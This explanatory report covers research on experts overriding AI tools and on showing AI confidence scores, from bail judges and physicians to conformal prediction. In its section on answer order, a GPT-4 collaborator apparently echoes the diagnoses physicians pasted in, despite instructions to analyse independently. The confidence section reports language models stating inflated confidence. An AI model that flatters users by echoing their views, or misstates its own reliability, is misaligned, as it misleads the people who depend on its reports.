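Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested the harder case, in which the tool works as intended, by studying bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm there scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ends, and recommends release or detention. Judges also see information the algorithm does not use, such as details of the charges. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the US National Bureau of Economic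 Research's summary of the research, reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. She improved on the algorithm if the defendants she released committed less misconduct than that group.

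A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody can observe how the detained defendants whom the algorithm would have released would have behaved. To estimate this, the researchers relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many defendants whom stricter judges would detain, and the researchers extrapolated from these defendants' outcomes to estimate misconduct among everyone below a given risk score.

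On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random. The pattern was similar when missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes were counted separately, so it is unlikely that the weaker judges were just concentrating on the most serious risks.

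The better and weaker judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest.

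These results are compatible with those from Allegheny County. The hotline staff there could look up the correct version of information that the model had received in a wrong form. The judges also had extra information, but most of them gave weight to things that did not predict misconduct. Context missing from the data is therefore a good reason to override the model only if it predicts the outcome and the expert weighs it sensibly. The expert's confidence is not enough to show this, because the judges who performed no better than chance presumably also thought they had reasons.

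Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on discretion suits every decision-maker. Giving more freedom to people with a record of good overrides would make sense, but few workplaces could identify them. The judges who overrode well were similar to the others in demographics and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. Finding them took years of court records and near-random assignment of cases, which a small social services office does not have.

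### Who gives the first opinion

Designers can also try to improve the expert's judgement by choosing whether the tool's answer appears before or after the expert forms their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing where they came from.

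In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the system's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. The system also produced a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis.

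| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the abstract) |

Both orders improved on conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The three-point difference between the orders was also not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions.

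The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so that group's seven-point gain includes anything the physicians would have gained from a second look without AI. The trial had no group to measure that separately. An average gain can also hide cases in which consulting the AI made the decision worse. For actionable decisions, scores rose in 52 of the AI-second cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Most of the falls were by one point out of four.

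Another weakness of the AI-second design is that the AI may repeat the physician's own opinion, which she could then mistake for confirmation. In a sample of 58 cases that the researchers examined afterwards, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of AI-second cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently, yet it apparently borrowed from the answers that physicians had pasted in, much as the models in Guo and colleagues' tests were swayed by suggestions.

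The office can still ask the expert first and avoid this problem if it runs the model on the file alone, stores the answer, and shows it only after the expert has recorded a view. A classifier like the one in the invented office doesn't have this problem, because the caseworker's opinion is not one of its inputs.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant improvement when physicians used an ordinary language model, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the collaborative design. That is plausible, but prior experience with AI could also explain it: 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary or the collaborative version would separate the two explanations.

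Forming a view first does not reliably reduce over-reliance either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it reduced over-reliance but made the tool less pleasant to use. In a study of heart-sound diagnosis, it did not help. It also takes longer, although the difference was small in Everett and colleagues' trial, where physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when the AI's advice came after their own assessment and 631 seconds when it came before.

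### Support without a recommendation

A tool can also help with the work before a decision and leave the conclusion to the expert. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of their tool for pilots, with eight pilots using each. All four showed a table of surrounding airports with weather, runway and fuel information. The first gave no further help. The second recommended up to three airports in an emergency. The third made no recommendations but marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, even during normal flight, so that pilots could prepare. The fourth combined these markings in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

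In the most informative scenario, a power cut closed the destination airport, Hamburg. The tool recommended nearby Hanover, which looked sensible, but it did not account for traffic, and Hanover would soon be full of other diverted aircraft. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking of this.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
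| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous markings | 4 of 8 |
| Markings, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. With eight pilots in each group, the other figures are very uncertain. Markings alone probably still influenced the pilots. The tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

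Recommendations didn't clearly save time either. When an engine failed, pilots using any of the three AI versions decided faster than those with the plain table, by 85 to 119 seconds on average. But when a passenger had a suspected heart attack, pilots with recommendations alone took about as long as those with the table. Pilots who had used the markings beforehand and then got a recommendation were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They had often already settled on an airport and only needed to confirm it, while the others had to check an unfamiliar suggestion under pressure.

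For 30 of the 32 pilots, the tool's main benefit was having the relevant information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. An organisation that wants to keep experts in charge might therefore start by bringing together the information they now look up in several systems, which carries less risk of steering them than recommendations do.

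Sivaraman and colleagues show that an AI display can steer physicians' decisions just by mentioning a treatment they might not otherwise consider. They built seven displays for sepsis treatment, only one of which gave an explicit recommendation. Others showed unusual features of the case, predicted risks or what clinicians had done for similar patients. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw a display that mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) considered giving them, and nine did so. Only one of the six physicians who saw no AI display considered them.

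Some of the influence was useful in that it made physicians think. One display highlighted a patient's history of heart-valve disease, which conflicted with a recent scan, and four of the five physicians who saw it looked for further evidence. Some physicians reconsidered their plan when they learned that few colleagues had chosen it. Because the researchers had chosen cases without a clear right answer, it is unknown whether the physicians' decisions improved, and it would be hard to say whether a recommendation would have worked better.

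### The case for letting AI decide alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence for letting a tool decide when it is more accurate than the expert. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

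People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same procedure and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help. They would have scored four percentage points higher by always following the AI, because their overrides did more harm than good. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at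 judging when to trust the AI, which they must do to override it selectively.

More recent results are similar. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians using the AI scored no higher than the AI alone. They took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and AI companies have since released considerably stronger models, so the AI alone might well score higher today. In the bail study, following the algorithm at each judge's existing release rate would have reduced misconduct without detaining more people. On this view, giving professionals the final say keeps them in control but leaves defendants and patients worse off.

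In Everett and colleagues' trial, someone had already done much of a doctor's work by examining the patient, ordering the tests and writing up the findings. The six cases were unpublished, but they resembled the exam questions on which developers often train language models. A high score on these cases supports letting AI propose diagnoses from a good write-up more than it supports removing the physician.

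Many decisions also have more than one aim. Hotline staff in Allegheny County must consider the allegation itself, recent investigations and available resources as well as risk. A worker who departs from the risk score may therefore agree with it but have a good reason not to investigate. By contrast, bail judges in the American city that Angelova and colleagues studied may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a model that predicts misconduct addresses the whole legal question.

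During a fault like the one in Allegheny County, an automatic system would act on every wrong score, and perhaps nobody would notice. Test accuracy figures don't usually account for a database that starts returning zeros. This is a reason to have people who can detect such faults, but it doesn't require them to decide every case. Regular checks of the inputs might have found the zeros in Allegheny County sooner than thousands of individual judgements did.

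The pooled experiments also have limits. Their results varied greatly, many participants were crowdworkers or students, and the studies ended before today's language models were common. The analysis excluded tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. When participants created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the person and AI together did somewhat better than the better of the two alone, although that gain was not statistically significant on its own.

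Dividing the work between the expert and the AI may be better than giving every decision to one of them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that AI handle only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better, but just three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain could easily be due to chance. A tool can also refer uncertain cases to the expert, which requires a usable measure of uncertainty.

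In the invented office, the 880 unflagged files are the obvious candidates for automation. Closing them without review would save 880 readings but leave 20 people or families without the action they need. If the office read a random tenth of these files, it would find about two of the 20 missed cases on average. That would help only a few of the people affected, but over several months managers would learn how many cases the tool misses and whether the number is rising. They could then decide openly how many misses to accept.

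### Who answers for the decision

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act doesn't require a person to make every decision. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

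These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the act lists as high-risk, including many in law enforcement and public services, and the later one covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

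Courts may consider how the expert used the tool as well as the outcome. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had read a scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Hospitals might therefore prefer two readings for legal reasons, even if the second did little for accuracy. The legal protection would be limited, since more than half of the jurors still found against the radiologist after two readings.

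Recommendations can also change how exposed to blame a decision-maker feels. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges expect from certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may, for instance, expect less blame if the person reoffends.

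Public scrutiny can also lead judges to follow the algorithm more, without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates among defendants hardly changed, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

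## Confidence scores

If a calibrated tool gives a flag a confidence score of 80%, about 80 of every 100 flags with that score are right. In the invented office, such scores could help a caseworker choose which of the 120 flags to check most carefully, which the average precision of 67% cannot do. One of the criminal investigators asked for a tool that indicates when it is unsure, and confidence scores are the usual way to build one.

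A percentage on the screen can mean either the probability that a file needs action, which is what most classifiers calculate, or the confidence that the system's output is correct. If the office flags every file above 30%, a file at 35% gets a flag that is more likely to be wrong than right. For an unflagged file at 20%, the confidence that it needs no action is 80%, but a caseworker who sees only "20%" next to the file could easily read it as very low confidence in the output.

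### How a classifier produces a score

A classifier calculates a raw number for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. With raw numbers of 2 for "needs action" and 0 for "no action", the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

Developers train a model to give high probabilities to the right answers on past cases. A flexible model can push these probabilities close to 100% on those cases and stay just as confident on new ones, where it makes more mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Chuan Guo and others that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and make many wrong predictions with high confidence.

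Developers can correct the scores after training. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw number by the same value *T* before applying softmax:

probability of answer *k* = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

They choose the value of *T* that makes the known outcomes most probable in a set of cases the model has not seen. If *T* is 2, the raw numbers 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the probability of "needs action" falls from 88% to 73%. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But an office that flags files above 30% would have to move its threshold, because temperature scaling also pulls low probabilities towards 50%.

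The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists two other corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning. With histogram binning, if outputs scored between 80% and 90% turn out to be right 70% of the time, the software shows 70% for all of them.

All three methods assume that new cases resemble those used for the correction. If files that need action became ten times rarer, precision would fall to about 15%, as calculated earlier, and a confidence score still shown as 67% would be far too high.

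### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of outputs in it:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a tool gives 100 outputs a confidence score of 0.9, and 75 are right. It gives another 100 a score of 0.6, and 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half of the outputs, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. This average understates the error in the 0.9 scores, which a busy expert is most likely to trust.

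The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 75 outputs were right in each group, the first group would be overconfident by 0.15 and the second underconfident by the same amount, giving an ECE of 0.15. A tester who used one bin for everything above 0.5 would find an average score of 0.75, an accuracy of 0.75 and an ECE of zero.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless. The office's tool is right on 940 of 1,000 files, so it could score every output 94% and have no calibration error. It could also score every flagged file 67% and every unflagged file 98%. Those scores would be accurate too, but the caseworker would learn nothing from them beyond the flag itself. To help with individual files, scores have to differ between right and wrong outputs.

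Suppose a better version gives 60 of the 120 flags a score of 90%, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 60 a score of 43%, and 26 of them are right. This version is also calibrated, but 34 of the 40 false flags now have the lower score. The Brier score reflects this improvement. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Marking all the flags 67% gives a Brier score of 0.22, and the better version gives 0.17.

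### Confidence stated by a language model

A language model also calculates probabilities, but they are for the next piece of text, and the same diagnosis can be worded in many ways. Companies often don't give users access to these probabilities. The simpler method is to ask the model to state a percentage with its answer. The model generates this percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, so its accuracy needs testing.

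The best recent models do fairly well on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some required careful calculation or picturing a physical scene, while others asked for a particular word in a well-known book or for facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

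| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| Random guess at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guess. According to the paper, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. A model can also lower its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, so the score doesn't measure calibration alone. The human comparison used one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Still, the scores vary enough to show that an office can't assume a model's stated confidence is reliable just because the model is new. Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent models in the test.

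Overall averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, while most models were underconfident on the easier sets of science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence changes too little as questions get harder or easier.

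To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also stated how likely their guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these estimates with probabilities from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. Over all the ranges, models that work through a problem before answering were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150.

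Even a strong recent model can be severely overconfident on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, far worse than the 0.09 that a flat forecast of 10% would have scored. Selecting problems by the model's own high estimates made overconfidence more likely. Open mathematical problems are also unlike casework, where someone has usually handled a similar file before.

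An office that uses a language model therefore needs to check the model's confidence percentages on its own files, with a separate check for difficult files. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, so even inaccurate percentages may be worth correcting. If answers marked 90% are right 75% of the time, the office can show 75% instead. It would have to repeat the check whenever the supplier updates the model.

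### Prediction sets

Instead of one answer with a percentage, a tool can give a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The usual method is called conformal prediction. The skin-lesion study *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* used a version with about 500 calibration cases. For a guarantee of 90%, the procedure goes like this:

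1. The developers set aside 500 cases with known answers that they have not used to train the model.
2. For each case, they calculate how badly the model's output fits the right answer. A simple measure is one minus the probability that the model gave to that answer.
3. They sort these 500 misfit scores from lowest to highest and take the 451st as the threshold.
4. For a new case, the software calculates a misfit score for every possible answer and includes each answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

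If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 20%. For a lesion with probabilities of 55% for melanoma, 30% for a harmless mole and 15% for something else, the doctor would see "melanoma or mole".

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 500, the misfit score for its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 501 ranks, so the probability that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated or even sensible, but a poor model needs larger sets. In the plant-disease study *MRC-Net*, a model whose top answer was right for only 38.9% of difficult photographs still reached 90.8% coverage, with sets averaging 2.68 diseases.

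The guarantee holds on average across all cases, not for each kind of case. In the invented office, the tool that never flags anything would achieve 90% coverage while missing every file that should be flagged. Developers can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each possible answer, but this makes the sets larger.

When only two answers are possible, a set that contains both means the tool cannot choose between them. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, which covers a form of lung cancer, advises doctors to read such a set as a sign that the measurements are inconclusive, and to monitor the patient more closely or order further tests rather than change the treatment. A set can also be empty if no answer fits well. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic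 uncertainty*, which covers multiple sclerosis, distinguishes sets with one answer, several answers and none, and finds the expected trade-off between confidence and precision. A doctor who requires 99% confidence will more often see a set with several answers.

The usefulness of a prediction set depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes. One reader recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, so larger sets do no harm. The other picks at random and is right only one time in three when there are three options. A real expert is somewhere in between and may choose less well when the set includes implausible answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a study of cervical cell samples, found that the sets reliably contained the true category but often added unlikely ones. The researchers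 compared the sets with labels from several experts, a stricter test than coverage alone.

There is little evidence on whether people decide better with sets, but some of it is encouraging. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites experiments by Babbar and colleagues in which sets raised people's accuracy. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that theory does not determine the best way to use a set, and that it is unclear how sets compare with other ways of showing uncertainty. A set of two diagnoses does not show whether the probabilities are 50% each or 75% and 21%, and a doctor might treat the patient differently in each case.

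### Numbers and words on the screen

Designers can show a score as a percentage, a frequency such as "right 8 times out of 10", or a phrase. Phrases are easy to read, but people interpret them differently. In 1964 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent wrote that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" in a report had meant odds ranging from 20% to 80%.

The UK intelligence community uses a fixed scale, the probability yardstick, to prevent this:

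| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The bands leave gaps, which suits analysts who choose a term by judgement, but software that calculates 77% needs an extra rule for scores that fall between bands. A fixed scale also helps only if readers know it. In experiments on a similar scale used in climate reports, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took phrases such as "very likely" to mean something less extreme than the official definition. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared next to the phrase. Showing "likely (67%)" in the office would take little space and let caseworkers tell a flag at 56% from one at 74%.

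Another option is to hide the number and let the expert choose how strict the tool should be. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records. Moving a slider towards "strict" removes the passages with lower probabilities and may change the suggested diagnosis. A clinician has to move the slider to see whether a suggestion depends on weak evidence. The clinicians in the study were confident in their decisions whether or not the software was right.

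### When to send a case to review

An organisation can also use the score to decide which outputs take effect directly and which go to a person. If *p* is the probability that the output is right, it should send the case to review when

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

If an error causes a loss of 50 units and a review uses 5, this means reviewing when 1 − *p* is more than 0.1, that is, when the score is below 0.9. The units can be money, working hours or anything else, as long as they are the same for both.

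The improved set of flags illustrates the rule. Accepting all 60 flags marked 90% has an expected cost of 300 (six errors at 50 each), the same as reviewing them (60 reviews at 5 each). Accepting all 60 flags marked 43% would leave 34 errors and cost 1,700, while reviewing them would again cost 300.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability *r*, a review costs 5 plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, and the rule is to review a case when *p* is below *r* − 0.1. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the cut-off falls to 0.85. It should fall further for cases that people also find hard.

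Different errors usually need different cut-offs. If a missed case costs 50, the office should review any unflagged file with more than a 10% probability of needing action. If acting on a false flag costs 10, it should review a flag only when its score is below 0.5. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a similar rule for medicine, in which the software makes a prediction only if its uncertainty is low and otherwise refers the case to the clinician. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally probable.

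When scores are overconfident, the rule skips the outputs that most need review. In the example used for ECE, 100 outputs marked 0.9 contained 25 errors. None of these outputs would go to review, because their score is not below 0.9. The errors would cost 1,250, while reviewing all 100 outputs would cost 500.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, estimated what such a rule could achieve. Twenty people solved visual puzzles with an AI's answer and its probability for each option. They got 60.5% right, while the AI alone got 60%. Accuracy would have been 69.5% if a rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was clearly more probable than the second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so a new group might do less well. But the result suggests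 that the probabilities contained useful information that people did not fully use.

### Experiments on showing scores

The first careful test had already found that people can respond sensibly to scores without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged 40 people, first making their own prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

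Participants who saw the scores switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see the scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores also had this effect when participants had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction. By this measure, the scores made trust better calibrated, but they did not significantly improve final accuracy.

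The likely reason is that participants' own judgment was less accurate than the model's. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Low scores marked cases that called for care, but participants found those cases difficult too. At high confidence, they and the model usually agreed, so there were few answers to change. Some participants saw a person's marital status when the model did not, but this made no clear difference. With only nine people in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy expected scores to help more when the expert and the model make different mistakes, as they might when a caseworker has spoken to the family and the model has only the file.

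Later studies also give mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a study by Tschandl and colleagues (2020) in which AI support with confidence scores improved medical diagnosis more than AI support without them. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw confidence levels followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with visual puzzles, adding probabilities to the AI's answer brought no significant gain, although participants rated that display the clearest. In a second experiment, with questions from the US law school admission test, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. The AI got 60% right by design, which is less accurate than most offices would accept, and each condition had 20 participants.

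Inaccurate confidence scores do harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but it displayed a different level of confidence to each.

| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy with the AI |
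|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Participants lost roughly 40% of the benefit when the confidence scores were ten points too high or too low. Those who saw the inflated scores accepted more wrong advice, and those who saw the low scores rejected more correct advice. Only 26% of the group with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, even after practice rounds.

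In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. Those with the overconfident AI accepted its wrong advice less often, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of its right answers, so their results did not improve significantly. Correcting the scores before anyone sees them is therefore better than adding a warning.

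Displayed confidence can also affect how people judge themselves. In the randomised experiment *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. The effect persisted after the AI was gone, and for most participants it made their self-assessment less accurate. A caseworker who has become more confident because the software always shows high scores is less able to tell which of her overrides are justified.

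### Fitting the score to the expert

An expert has to combine the tool's confidence with their own, which can be difficult even when the tool's scores are perfectly calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that in some situations no sensible way of using calibrated scores leads to the best decisions. By "sensible" they mean that a person who becomes more concerned, or sees a higher score, never becomes less willing to act.

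Suppose 200 files fall into four groups of 50, based on how worried the caseworker is and how likely the tool says the file is to need action. The table shows the share of each group that really needs action.

| | Tool shows 40% | Tool shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker is not worried | 10% | 80% |
| Caseworker is worried | 70% | 40% |

The tool is calibrated, since 40% of the files marked 40% need action, as do 60% of those marked 60%. The caseworker's worry also helps predict which files need action, since 55% of the files that worry her do, compared with 45% of the others. She may have learned something from a phone call that is missing from the tool's data, which would explain the 70%. When the tool's score is high and she is also worried, both may be based on the same dramatic but unreliable report.

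If errors in both directions are equally serious, the best policy is to act on the 80% and 70% groups and leave the other two, which gives 150 correct decisions out of 200. But the caseworker would have to act on a worrying file with a low score and leave a worrying file with a higher one, which nobody would do without seeing the table. The best sensible policy is to act unless both signals are low, which gives 140 correct decisions.

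Scores are aligned with the expert if the probability that action is needed never falls when the score, the expert's concern or both are higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that developers can achieve this by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the expert's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the caseworker would first record whether she is worried, and the tool would then show 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%. She could reach 150 by following the score. The method therefore needs an expert-first design and enough past cases that record both the expert's initial opinion and the outcome.

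The gains in a controlled test were small. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an online card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers controlled which cards players saw so that the players' own confidence fit the AI's well in some groups and badly in another.

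When players had started with the wrong colour, those in the well-aligned groups ended up with the better guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But these groups had also seen different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. Comparing two groups that saw equally misleading cards, one with the original scores and one with scores adjusted for the players' confidence, isolates the effect of alignment better. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the player's first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

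Software can also estimate how likely the expert is to be right on the case at hand. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of income prediction as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's 2020 experiment. They fitted a simple set of rules to each participant's earlier decisions, let the participant correct the rules, and applied them to similar cases with known answers. The software could then compare the person's likely accuracy with the AI's. In an experiment with 293 people, this comparison led to more appropriate trust than the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and it improved final decisions. It also addresses a weakness in the 2020 experiment, where a low AI confidence score encouraged people to rely on themselves even if they were likely to do worse. However, a caseworker might object to software that estimates her error rate, and her employer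 could use the figures for other purposes.

### Fewer overrides and better decisions

Some researchers judge confidence scores by how often users reject the tool's output. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* that a new scoring framework cut the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. The diagnoses came from 6,689 heart and circulation cases in a US hospital database. The paper presents the drop as a sign of better alignment between AI and clinicians.

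A language model, Qwen 2.5, read the records and produced a diagnosis, a confidence between 70% and 99%, and a rating of how clear its own explanation was. A formula then combined the stated confidence, the similarity between the model's diagnosis and the one in the patient's record, and a score for the length of the text. The researchers counted an override if the total was below a threshold, although no clinician had accepted or rejected any of the diagnoses.

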